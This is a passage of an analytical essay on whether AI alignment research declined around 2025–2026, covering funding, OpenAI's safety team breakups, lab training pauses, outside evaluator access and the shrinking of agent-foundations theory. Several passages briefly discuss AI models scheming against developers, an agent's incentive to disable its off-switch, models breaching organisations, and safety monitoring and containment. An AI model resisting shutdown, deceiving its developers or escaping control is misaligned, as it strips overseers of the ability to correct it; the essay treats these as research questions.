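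Funding fell while political interest was at its height, mostly because FTX collapsed, and it recovered in 2025, the year of the political retreat. Applications to the MATS summer research fellowship rose by about half between 2025 and 2026, so newcomers weren't put off either. If the politics of 2025 had caused an alignment winter, funding would have fallen sharply that year or the next, and there is no such fall in the totals.

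The paper counts are weaker evidence here than they seem, because publication delay means that much of the work behind the 2025 papers was finished or under way before Vance spoke in Paris. The counts show that the retreat did not interrupt work already in progress. The Chinese figures run into 2026 and are still rising, but Chinese researchers were not depending on the US or British government.

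The dates also don't rule out a smaller effect. Funding might have grown faster with government help. Donors may even have given more because governments were retreating, in which case the field would have lost public money and gained private money in the same year. Comparing total funding before and after can't separate these possibilities. A better test would compare similar groups, such as university laboratories that relied on federal grants and nonprofits that relied on philanthropists, to see whether their funding diverged after 2025.

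### Universities may feel it later

Defenders of the political explanation can reply that it's too early to judge. Most papers from a federal grant usually appear two to four years after the award, so a steep drop in awards in 2025 would show up in publications mainly between 2027 and 2029. Doctoral training takes even longer, and a student who began in 2024 may not finish until 2029 or 2030. A university that admits fewer students now will therefore produce fewer experienced researchers at the end of the decade. Alignment organisations already complain that they can't find enough senior people to supervise juniors.

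This argument is reasonable for papers and people, and the 2025 figures don't refute it. It is weaker for money, because if federal support for alignment fell in 2025, that year's grant awards should already show it. It is also weaker for government institutes, which employ their researchers directly, so a real cut would usually lead to unfilled posts or departures within a year or so.

Private donors could easily replace lost university grants at the level of spending planned for 2026, but they may not want to. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers are already short of time, and supporting a university department for ten years is very different from funding a new nonprofit for two. If the missing students turn out to matter, the shortage could arrive in 2029 or 2030, by which time Congress may have been worried about AI for years.

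## Did the labs and the capabilities boom crowd alignment out?

Another explanation is that competition between frontier labs raises the price of researchers and computing power, so each company reserves both for models it can sell. Its safety team then loses staff, or the freedom to choose its own work, and outside researchers can't take over because they have no access to the newest models. There is some evidence for every part of this explanation, most of it from OpenAI. It is harder to tell whether the total amount of alignment research has fallen as a result, because people who leave one company's safety team often continue their research elsewhere.

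If pay rises faster than funding, an organization can afford fewer researchers even as its budget grows. Suppose a nonprofit has $4 million a year for salaries and employs 20 researchers at $200,000 each. If competition from the labs doubles the going rate and donors raise the salary budget to $6 million, the nonprofit can employ only 15. Planned funding for AI safety more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, but without a headcount for 2026 we cannot tell how much of the increase will go to higher pay.

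### OpenAI's promise to Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control systems smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six anonymous sources familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to that. OpenAI reviewed computing budgets every quarter, and when the team asked for extra chips between reviews, executives routinely refused. The team still published an experiment in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

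Nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. One source said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first with most of the computing power arriving in the fourth year. The team lasted about ten months, so on an even schedule it would have been due about 4.2% (20% × 10/48). daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the amount it received at 1–2%. If both percentages refer to the same total, the team got roughly a quarter to a half of what it was due on that schedule. If OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year, it was still on schedule when it closed the team, so the pledge committed it to very little.

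The promise also referred to a fixed amount, the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's total doubled every year, 5% of the 2023 amount would be 2.5% of the total a year later and 1.25% a year after that. OpenAI could have kept its promise by giving alignment the same amount of computing power each year, even as alignment's share of the total halved annually.

Demand for products probably made chips scarce, but a feud at OpenAI may have helped decide which teams got them. Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained that safety had come second to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled for computing power. Five of Kahn's sources backed him and said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove chief executive Sam Altman and OpenAI's staff forced Altman's return. Sutskever, the only member of the team with enough influence to win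 arguments over chips, never came back to work. Another source said the trouble had begun before the vote.

### Where the people went

OpenAI has closed or dispersed several teams with safety or alignment in their remit.

| Team | What it did | When OpenAI broke it up | Where the staff went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling superhuman systems | May 2024 | Both leaders resigned, and about 25 others moved to other jobs at OpenAI |
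| Mission Alignment | Explained the company's mission to employees and the public | By February 2026 | Seven people moved to other teams |
| Preparedness | Assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks | July 2026, according to a report that OpenAI disputes | Senior staff in existing teams took over the work |

Only Superalignment was mainly an alignment research team. Mission Alignment had a misleading name. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes its purpose as promoting the company's aim of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone, and OpenAI called it "a support function", according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. A company spokesperson said its members would do similar work in their new roles. The team's closure is some evidence of OpenAI's priorities, but no one has pointed to any alignment research that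 the field lost as a result.

The end of Superalignment was a real loss for alignment research, though the field probably lost fewer than 27 researchers. If, for example, 15 of the 25 remaining staff continued alignment work at OpenAI, five took alignment jobs at other companies and five moved to products, OpenAI would have lost ten alignment researchers but the field only five. These numbers are hypothetical, as nobody has published the real split. Leike continued the same kind of work at Anthropic, while Sutskever's new company combines safety with building more capable models. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, also went to Anthropic but later moved to the AI start-up Thinking Machines, which Lilian Weng also joined, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

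The departures went beyond one team. In Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), a former researcher claimed that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by that August. This is the best evidence of a steep decline at OpenAI itself, but it comes from a single former employee and doesn't show how many of those who left stopped doing safety research.

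OpenAI was still doing alignment research a year after it closed Superalignment, its best-known alignment team. In its 2025 review, Arb Research found no named successor to Superalignment and no public alignment agenda at the company, but it did find an alignment team, six groups under the heading of "safety systems" and plans for a new team on misalignment. It listed 13 OpenAI publications and other outputs for the year, compared with 14 from Google DeepMind and 21 from Anthropic. Some of OpenAI's papers dealt with central alignment problems, such as training models not to scheme against their developers. These lists are selective, so they are a poor guide to which company did more.

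The labs have also been hiring. The same review lists at least a dozen safety teams at Anthropic, covering interpretability, control and the testing of alignment methods, among other subjects. McAleese's headcount includes an alignment and safety group that Meta founded in 2025, although he estimated that it had only five people.

### Does a safety team need to be separate?

A safety team can lose its independence even if nobody loses a job. In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety into its research division, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) also covers a memo by Mark Chen, who oversees research at OpenAI, about the strain that faster releases put on safety work. The Financial Times reported that later that month OpenAI broke up the Preparedness team. In The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed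 catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to a new head of safety, Saachi Jain.

The two accounts differ mostly over whether this still counts as a team. Something similar happened in 2025, when a spokesperson said preparedness work was spread across several teams. That arrangement was not permanent, as OpenAI recruited Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead Preparedness. Scandinaro now works on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves, which may be closer to alignment than his old job was.

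In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes argued in 2024 for moving Superalignment's researchers into the wider research division, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that OpenAI would give safety enough priority there. The Next Web gives a similar argument for dispersing Preparedness. A central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, while people who work beside the engineers can change how the engineers build the model. But a separate team can be held responsible for its judgement, and can object to a release without answering to the people who want to ship it.

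Each argument seems right about a different kind of work. Alignment research often consists of changing how a model is trained and observing the result, so researchers benefit from working closely with the people who train it. Deciding whether a finished model is safe to release requires more distance from those people. A merger could therefore weaken safety decisions but help alignment research, provided managers don't move the researchers to product work.

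The resignations at OpenAI also don't by themselves show that the company was driving out safety staff in particular. That would require comparing safety staff's departure rate with everyone else's. The head of safety, the ethics lead and the "chief futurist" who once ran Mission Alignment have all left, but The Next Web cites a count of twelve executive departures in 2026, and those leaving included the chief revenue officer and Brad Lightcap, a former finance and operating chief. OpenAI also closed its video app, Sora, after Altman told staff to cut back on "side quests", so commercial pressure has hurt some products as well.

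### Pledges to pause and actual pauses

Anthropic made the clearest change of policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A rewritten version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This directly supports the crowding-out argument, since the exception is about competition. But the policy governs when Anthropic trains and releases models, not how much it spends on alignment research, so it could keep hiring researchers under either version.

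Six months later, both companies did pause some training. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and announced new security measures. OpenAI paused training again in September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra soon afterwards. Anthropic at first saw no need to pause, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. But by the end of August, it said it had paused for several weeks its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise.

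The pauses are good evidence that competition does not always override safety, because the companies lost time while rivals were still training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's new requirements, including safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough), slow its releases. But companies took these steps after their models had attacked or breached other organisations, so the steps may be better evidence of how companies act after an embarrassing failure than of how they act in an ordinary year.

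Most of the new effort also goes to work other than alignment research. OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, which makes it about one-sixth of the total. That is slightly below the 20% share OpenAI promised Superalignment, but if the New Yorker's figure is right, it is much more than the company's alignment researchers ever got. But monitoring mainly catches bad behaviour after a model has attempted it. OpenAI also now trains frontier models without live internet access, because it cannot yet rely on alignment to prevent harm. Such containment substitutes for alignment, and OpenAI would need it less if the research had gone further.

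Some of the work is alignment research. OpenAI studies what makes a model's reasoning easier or harder to monitor, and it demands stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. Producing this evidence requires new tests, and OpenAI doesn't say how many people develop them.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This shows that a lab can take people off products even during a boom, but hardly any of the work is alignment research. Keeping customers' data private, for instance, doesn't change a model's goals. Adding these engineers to McAleese's estimate of 40 safety researchers at Anthropic would raise the total to about 190, even though nobody new was working on alignment.

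### What outside researchers can see

Academics and nonprofits can't study a model properly if they can only send it questions. Many alignment experiments require the model's weights, its training data, or versions saved partway through training. Labs keep most of this secret, partly to stop competitors from copying them, so a capabilities boom could make outside research harder even if outsiders are well funded.

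In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give outside researchers a little more access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will get source code, training data, saved versions of models and conversations with staff, depending on what each project needs. Apollo will investigate whether training has encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire will examine the inside of models during training. Much of this is alignment research that outsiders could rarely have done before.

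The programme is also small, with Apollo sending six people for four months, or two person-years. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

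Political pressure probably did more than competition to persuade OpenAI to give outsiders this access. The company linked the programme to the voluntary accord that it and others signed at the White House in September. California has also sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The allegation is unproven, but a company facing such a lawsuit has an obvious reason to invite respected outsiders in. Most academics gain nothing from the arrangement and still depend on models that anyone can download. These are useful for many experiments but usually less capable than the labs' best models.

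### Is alignment's share of AI falling?

A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* compared its figures with a chart of capabilities researchers and suggested that their number was growing by 30–40% a year. McAleese's curve gives 21% a year for technical safety staff. If safety staff grow at a rate *g* and capabilities staff at a faster rate *h*, the ratio between them halves after

years = ln 2 / ln[(1 + *h*) / (1 + *g*)]

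With *g* at 21% and *h* at 35%, the ratio would halve in about 6.3 years. The ratio therefore falls slowly even with a gap of 14 percentage points, but the result is very sensitive to both rates. The table shows the halving time for three estimates of growth in safety staff since 2022 or earlier.

| Growth in safety staff | Capabilities staff grow 30% | 35% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% a year | 6.1 years | 4.6 years | 3.7 years |
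| 21% a year | 9.7 years | 6.3 years | 4.8 years |
| 26% a year | 22.2 years | 10.0 years | 6.6 years |

If older safety organisations grew linearly from one person, as McAleese once assumed, the safety field has been growing by 56% a year and the ratio is rising. The 35% is the weaker of the two numbers because it comes from a comment under a forum post. A relative decline in staff is plausible on these figures but far from established.

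Spending figures suggest the opposite. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them. After their first-quarter results, the Financial Times put their combined plans for 2026 at about $725 billion.

| | 2025 | 2026, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Outside funding for AI safety | $566m | $1,852m |
| Capital spending by the four companies | $410bn | $725bn |
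| Safety funding as a share of capital spending | 0.14% | 0.26% |

The companies' spending would rise by 77% and safety funding by 227%, so safety funding would nearly double as a share of their spending. This assumes that funders pay everything they planned. They would have to pay about $1 billion, or 54% of the planned amount, to keep the share at its 2025 level. If they paid half, the share would fall slightly, to 0.13%. Amazon and Alphabet have raised their spending plans since the spring. If the four companies spent $800 billion in total and funders paid every grant, the share would be 0.23%.

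The two measures disagree partly because McAleese's growth rate covers 2010 to 2025, while the funding figures cover a single exceptional year in which large donors arrived. Funding can also triple in a year, which is much less time than it takes to train researchers. If the new money creates jobs, growth in safety staff may rise above 21% in the next few years, and the gap with capabilities staff could close.

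The number of capabilities researchers and the amount of capital spending are both weak denominators. There is no agreed line between a capabilities researcher and someone who makes a chatbot follow instructions, and the same person may do both in a week. Counting only people also ignores computing power, which the Superalignment team lacked more than it lacked staff. Capital spending includes data centres that run online shops and advertising as well as AI. Data centres also last for years, so spending in 2026 doesn't measure use in 2026. The four companies' capital budgets leave out salaries. Higher capital spending isn't necessarily bad for alignment either, because a safety team can use a data centre as easily as a product team can.

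The money ratio has a worse problem as a test of this explanation because it compares outside grants with company spending. If labs are crowding out alignment, the loss should appear inside the labs, which publish no alignment budgets. The most useful figure would be the share of each lab's research computing that its alignment teams receive, measured the same way every year. The closest available figure is Superalignment's 1–2%, which covers one team at one company for less than a year.

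### Could alignment research manage without the boom?

The opponent of a pause who in 2023 predicted another alignment winter thought that capabilities research had rescued alignment research rather than crowding it out. People seldom get a complicated system right at the first attempt, so alignment researchers need capable models on which to test and correct their ideas. The opponent thought most of the theory and small experiments from before GPT-3 were of little use for later models, and that some were misleading. Halting progress at GPT-4, the opponent argued, would leave researchers studying a model that developers could already align fairly well, with no experiments that could refute mistaken ideas.

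If companies kept improving chips during a pause in training larger models, the computing power available for a given price would keep growing. At the pace of 2006 to 2021, when it doubled every two and a half years, it would be 16 times higher after ten years. When the pause ended, companies could build much more capable models almost at once, and researchers would have less time to study the models in between.

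If this argument is right, a falling ratio of safety staff to capabilities staff is less worrying, because capabilities research produces the models that alignment researchers experiment on. The publication record fits the argument reasonably well, since most of the growth in safety papers came after ChatGPT's release. But the field also became better funded and more fashionable at about the same time as models improved, so we can't tell from the record how much each contributed.

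Alignment research was also more productive in the supposed winter before GPT-3 than one would expect from the argument. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they had tested on simulated robots and Atari games. These small experiments led to perhaps the most widely used alignment method, although researchers needed capable language models to show how useful it was.

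Alignment researchers also don't run out of questions as soon as models stop improving. They need models capable enough to show the behaviour they want to study, but they don't necessarily need a more capable model every few months. Anthropic's automated researchers, for example, did most of their experiments on small open models. If a careful study takes a year and a new generation of models appears every six months, the study's results will be two generations old by the time it finishes.

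The objection to a pause is harder to answer for superhuman systems. If the failures that matter most appear only in models smarter than their overseers, extra years with today's models may not reveal them. But studying those failures would then require building the dangerous system before anyone knows how to control it, which is what supporters of a pause want to avoid. People's answers depend largely on whether they expect to have time for another attempt if the first fails.

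The boom can also produce better models without giving alignment researchers the resources to study them. Superalignment's staff couldn't get enough chips even though they worked at one of the world's leading AI companies. The pauses of 2026 lasted only a few weeks, which is too short to show whether alignment research would dwindle without new models. A pause of several years would test this if researchers recorded how often they learned something new from the existing models.

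## Did effort move away from the original alignment problem?

The founders of alignment research wanted to know how to control a machine smarter than any person. Most safety researchers today study language models that companies already sell. Critics suspect that the field grew by changing its subject and neglected the original question, especially its theory. This would be a shift within the field rather than a winter, though someone who cares only about the original question would see little difference.

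### Theory and experiment

Agent foundations is the mathematics of goal-directed agents. Its researchers study idealised agents rather than particular programs, hoping to learn what would be true of any sufficiently capable system.

One of their problems concerns the off-switch. Suppose an agent expects value *V* if it keeps running and *S* if its operators switch it off. If *V* is larger than *S*, the agent gains by disabling the switch. Its designers could add a reward for being switched off, but if that makes *S* larger than *V*, the agent gains by provoking its operators into switching it off. To make the agent indifferent, the designers would have to keep *S* equal to *V* in every situation, including ones they never imagined. Even then, the agent would have no reason to keep the switch working.

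An empirical researcher would instead give a current model a task in which it can disable its own off-switch, count how often it does so, then change the training and count again. The results apply to a real system but may not apply to its successor. The mathematical argument applies to every agent that meets its assumptions, but a language model trained on human text may not meet them, because it may not be maximising anything.

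Researchers can also study superhuman systems without much theory, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did, so a decline in theory doesn't prove that work on superhuman systems has declined. There is no yearly count of that work, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, and that researchers had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped.

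### How many theorists are left?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned to mathematical research in 2013 and gave it up in 2024 to work on policy and public communication. It still considered the alignment problem unsolved and important, but said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before companies built dangerous systems, so it would try to persuade governments to stop them.

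*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists three active agent foundations groups with a total of eight FTEs: Dovetail has five, CORAL two and Orthogonal one. MIRI alone had ten before it closed its research.

| | 2017 | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTEs in agent-foundations groups | 12 | 12 | 18 | 8 |
| FTEs in all technical AI safety | 110 | 154 | 522 | 604 |
| Share | 10.9% | 7.8% | 3.4% | 1.3% |

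McAleese holds headcounts constant, which probably makes theory's early share too low, so the relative decline is clear. By comparison, groups that test models had 100 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025.

The absolute decline is less certain. If MIRI's researchers are left out from 2024 onwards, agent foundations fell from 18 FTEs to 8, a drop of 56% that has lasted two years. That would meet the staffing half of this reference's test for a winter, applied to agent foundations alone. But McAleese lists the Alignment Research Center separately, as theoretical research, with four FTEs. Adding them makes the fall 22 to 12, or 45%, which doesn't meet the test. Some of MIRI's researchers may also have continued the work independently, and with numbers this small, a few people can change the result. If five of the ten continued, the fall in agent foundations would be 28%.

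Theoretical work may be moving from specialised nonprofits to universities, where a count of safety organisations would miss it. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the 60 projects funded by the British government's Alignment Project span mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. If only 15 of these projects were mainly theoretical, with one full-time researcher each, they would employ more people than the three remaining agent-foundations groups.

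### Eight grants for corrigibility

In 2026 Max Harms began running a small fund for research on corrigibility, or getting AI systems to accept correction. The fund planned to give more than $100,000 in grants and a similar sum in prizes, according to *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026). In the first round, over 100 applicants asked for a total of about $2.5 million. Harms had at most $150,000 to give and funded eight of them, for a total of $132,000, according to *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*.

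Funding eight out of 100 applications is weak evidence of severe neglect, because the Alignment Project funded about the same proportion with far more money. The quality of the applications matters more than the approval rate. On first reading, Harms rated about 75% as not promising, 15% as promising and 10% as very promising (*How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*), so the eight grants could have covered most of the very promising ones. He also thinks a fund should usually turn down marginal projects, because most of the benefit comes from a few exceptional ones.

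Harms still believed that many more applicants deserved money. If the roughly 25 applicants he rated promising or better had asked for the average amount, about $25,000, funding them all would have cost around $625,000. That is about 0.03% of what the main AI safety funders planned to give in 2026. The field could easily afford these projects, so they went unfunded because of how donors divide their money or because donors' staff have little time to look for small grants.

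Some of the rejected applicants may have found funding since. Harms advised many of them to apply to Lightcone Commons, which has far more money to give. Theorists may also benefit from Coefficient Giving's $10 million grant for Jacob Tsimerman's institute, if the institute works on alignment theory. The grant is nearly 50 times what the corrigibility fund had awarded in grants and prizes by November, according to Manifund's figures.

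### Directions that rise, merge and fade

The dataset of 323 events in AI safety since 2005 shows the decline of theory over a longer period. The foundations and strategy category, which includes agent foundations, accounts for 67% of events up to 2013 but only 6% from 2024 onwards.

These percentages exaggerate the change. The 67% up to 2013 is six of only nine events, spread over nine years, while the 6% in the latest period is about five of 82 events, in two and a half years. The compiler also researched recent years more thoroughly. The figures are good evidence that other kinds of work overtook theory, but not that theorists did less than before.

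Keyword searches of papers posted on the arXiv website give a second view.

| Papers per year | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 69 | 125 | 657 |
| Learning from human preferences | 25 | 275 | 1,777 |
| All AI safety, each paper counted once | 351 | 890 | 3,813 |

The number of interpretability papers rose almost tenfold, roughly in line with safety papers as a whole. Learning from human preferences merged into ordinary AI development. The dataset's last event under its old name, "reward modelling", is from 2017, but papers on it multiplied because every company that trains a chatbot now uses something like it. Agent foundations seems to have faded. The dataset records only one event for it after 2021, MIRI's change of course. But a keyword search is a bad way to measure this work, because hardly any papers used the phrase "agent foundations" before 2024, even when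 the work was flourishing. MIRI also kept much of its research private for some years because it feared helping companies build more capable AI.

The dataset also compares each direction's papers with its grants:

ratio = papers / (average papers per dollar across the field × the direction's dollars)

A ratio of 1 means that a research direction produced as many papers as expected from its funding. The ratio is about 37 for interpretability, because the dataset contains only about $1 million in grants for it. It is below 1 for agent foundations, scalable oversight and governance.

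Interpretability's ratio of 37 counts only grants as funding, so it leaves out what Anthropic pays its own interpretability team and the $50 million that the start-up Goodfire raised from investors. Agent foundations researchers often wrote for forums or kept results private, so their low ratio does not mean they wasted their money. The comparison is more useful for showing how quickly donors can change direction. Testing models had no identifiable grants in the dataset before 2024 and then received about $97 million, nearly all of it in two years. Donors could fund a revival of theory just as fast, though finding the theorists would take longer.

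### Absorption into product work

The forum post that imagined safety research slowing as AI nears a tipping point offers one explanation for the shift. As models improve, companies hire more safety researchers to make their products behave well. The work is difficult, interesting and increasingly important, and the models already look so much like the systems people feared that studying them seems natural. If there is a deep theoretical problem underneath, fewer people may be working on it just when it starts to matter.

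The post adds a less obvious cause. Researchers now rely on AI agents, so they may drift towards work that the agents do well. Experiments that an agent can run overnight take researchers little effort, while conceptual work starts to look slow. The post recommends reserving a meaningful minority of funding for a wide range of ideas, including research that AI systems seem bad at.

This explains the choices of newcomers better than it explains the loss of MIRI's team. MIRI stopped because its leaders preferred politics, not because a company hired its staff. But newcomers matter a great deal because the field has grown so fast, and their incentives do favour product work. Jan Kulveit's group in Prague studies systems made up of many agents. In the discussion of Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), he said that the group had ideas in 2023 for making language models more capable, but worked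 on theory instead. For the next two years it struggled to keep people and raise money, though its funding has since improved.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defended product work in the same discussion, arguing that safety researchers who work with real products notice simple improvements that others miss and learn how training carries over to new situations. He would like people who can do both kinds of work to alternate between them. But he admits that companies can often assign product work to staff with no particular interest in safety, which weakens the case for giving it to scarce alignment researchers.

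Another participant went further, drawing on Wei Dai's distinction between legible problems, which companies and politicians can see, and illegible ones. The participant argued that companies will eventually fix the faults that annoy customers, so solving those early gains little, while time spent on problems that nobody else sees yet is harder to replace. Someone replied that a fault can be visible enough for a company to work on it but not enough to make the world wait for a solution. Both points seem right, and they suggest that research making hidden problems visible is especially valuable, whether it uses proofs or experiments.

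### Did pragmatic alignment build capabilities?

Richard Ngo worked on safety at DeepMind and governance at OpenAI before turning to agent foundations, so he has a stake in that field's reputation. He argues that what he calls "pragmatic alignment" did more to build powerful AI than to control it, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning.

Ngo traces the problem to a reasonable argument by Paul Christiano, who had written several papers on agent foundations. Christiano argued that companies might reach human-level AI by extending existing methods, without any new insight into intelligence, so alignment researchers should learn to align systems of that kind. By 2018 he and others had proposed several ways of supervising systems smarter than people. They built reinforcement learning from human feedback as a first step, but Ngo says the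 more ambitious steps mostly never followed.

The first step turned out to be very valuable commercially. OpenAI researchers with safety motives also worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly because a model that can look things up might be more honest. Much of WebGPT's code went into ChatGPT, which a member of the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Researchers who moved between the labs took similar methods to DeepMind and Anthropic.

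Some of them also argued that faster progress now would leave less room for a sudden jump later. Ngo objects that people made this argument for algorithms, investment and public awareness. If safety researchers speed up every ingredient of AI, none remains scarce enough to slow progress later.

Christiano replies that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good example conversations, without human feedback. Ngo doubts this, partly because OpenAI's raters had preferred a model trained with feedback to one over a hundred times larger trained without it. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, points out that OpenAI had trained the smaller model to produce answers those same raters liked.

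Marks makes a broader defence. He thinks it is poor science to avoid a question because its answer might improve capabilities, or to skip a simple method before trying a complicated one. If researchers had tested debate between AI systems without first studying human feedback, they could not have known whether a good result came from the debate or from the human ratings. He also thinks alignment progress will always help sales, because many of the faults customers notice are failures of alignment. But he accepts the logic of the charge, and says that if Christiano and others made things worse, he should change his own work, because he would have made the same choices.

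Ngo's account of where ChatGPT came from is convincing. It is much harder to know whether the world would be safer if those researchers had done something else, and Ngo doesn't claim to know. His argument matters here mainly because it affects which papers count as alignment research. The field has boomed if it includes the 1,777 papers on human preferences from 2025, but anyone who agrees with Ngo will exclude most of them and find a much smaller field.

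He values experiments as well as theory. He praises Owain Evans's experiments on language models and Anthropic's early interpretability work because the researchers were trying to understand something surprising. He objects to research that only tests whether a method works.

### Leaving because the problem looks easier

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks current strategies will be enough, left his safety job in December 2025. A month later, David Dalrymple cut his estimate of extinction risk to 5–8%.

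According to Transformer, they are optimistic partly because language models learn a good deal about human values from text. Garriga-Alonso also thinks developers can fail many times and learn from it, because new models are expensive and improve gradually, so no single model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

Both arguments make agent foundations look less urgent. If values come mostly from text, nobody has to write them down mathematically. If developers get many attempts, they don't need a theory that works the first time.

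The main reply is that neither argument has been tested on models far beyond human ability. Greenblatt expects that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" at that point. A model could also understand human values without acting on them, since even a good liar has to understand what other people want. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI at Berkeley, believes that safe AI is possible but that companies won't make AI safe enough without regulation. If he is right, researchers could solve the technical problem and companies could still ignore the solution.

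Optimism came too late to explain the fall in agent-foundations staff. MIRI gave up its research nearly two years before Garriga-Alonso left. Its leaders thought theory would take too long, while he thinks it isn't needed. People with opposite views of the danger can make the same decision about theory. Lower estimates of risk also don't always lead people to leave. Dalrymple was still a programme director at a British government research agency when he lowered his estimate.

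### Did theory fail on its merits?

Perhaps people left theory because it wasn't working. None of the methods that companies use to align models came from agent foundations. The assumptions that make the mathematics possible, such as that an agent has a fixed goal, may not hold for any real system. Some sceptics think intelligence is too messy for a theory as neat as Newton's physics. One early contributor to agent foundations calls the work enormous fun but sees little connection to the AI systems that companies are building. Marks adds that researchers who judge ideas by argument alone can easily follow intellectual fashions.

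These are good reasons for a funder to prefer experiments. But so few people have worked on agent foundations that its lack of results is weak evidence about what a larger effort would find. If MIRI had ten researchers from 2013 to 2023, as in the table, and the three surviving groups were always their present size, the total is about 150 person-years. That is a quarter of the work the whole technical safety field now does in one year.

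Money was also scarce from early on. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest donor, gave MIRI $3.75 million and OpenAI $30 million. One of its staff explained that agent foundations had won little support among AI researchers, few of whom took the danger seriously at the time. A funder that relies on researchers' support to judge a subfield can't tell whether it is unpopular because it is wrong or because few people understand it.

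Theory has also been useful in a way that doesn't show up in products. Theorists worried about systems that pursue their own goals and deceive their trainers long before any model could do either. Experimenters now test for these behaviours. The best argument for theory may be that it helps experimenters decide what to look for. If so, the field needs some theorists, but not necessarily hundreds.

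### Telling a change of method from neglect

Scientists often abandon a method because they have found a better one. To check whether this happened in alignment, researchers could list the questions that theorists considered open in, say, 2020, and find out what happened to each. Of 40 such questions, researchers might have answered 5, shown that 10 don't apply to language models, and begun to study another 15 by experiment. The other 10 would count as neglected if nobody could say why work on them had stopped. The off-switch problem would also count as neglected if experiments covered only models with little to gain from staying on.

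As a second check, empirical researchers could use smaller models to predict, before a new model comes out, how it will behave when it has a chance to deceive its developers or escape their control. If their predictions hold up over several generations of models, experiments are doing what theory was supposed to do. If the predictions keep failing and nobody is trying to explain why, the field has too little theory.

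Funders could check whether they neglect theory by having reviewers rate theoretical and empirical proposals on the same scale, then comparing how often each kind is funded at equal ratings. A lower success rate for theory would show a bias that funders couldn't see from the total number of grants. The rating criteria could also put theory at a disadvantage. UK AISI assesses applications to the Alignment Project partly on feasibility and "actionability", and a proof about machines that don't exist yet could score badly on both, however good it was.

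People who leave could also say what would change their minds. Ngo suggests that researchers publish the beliefs their big decisions depend on, and publicly acknowledge when one turns out to be wrong. Garriga-Alonso has more or less published his. One of his main reasons for leaving would no longer hold if a new model leapt far ahead of its rivals.
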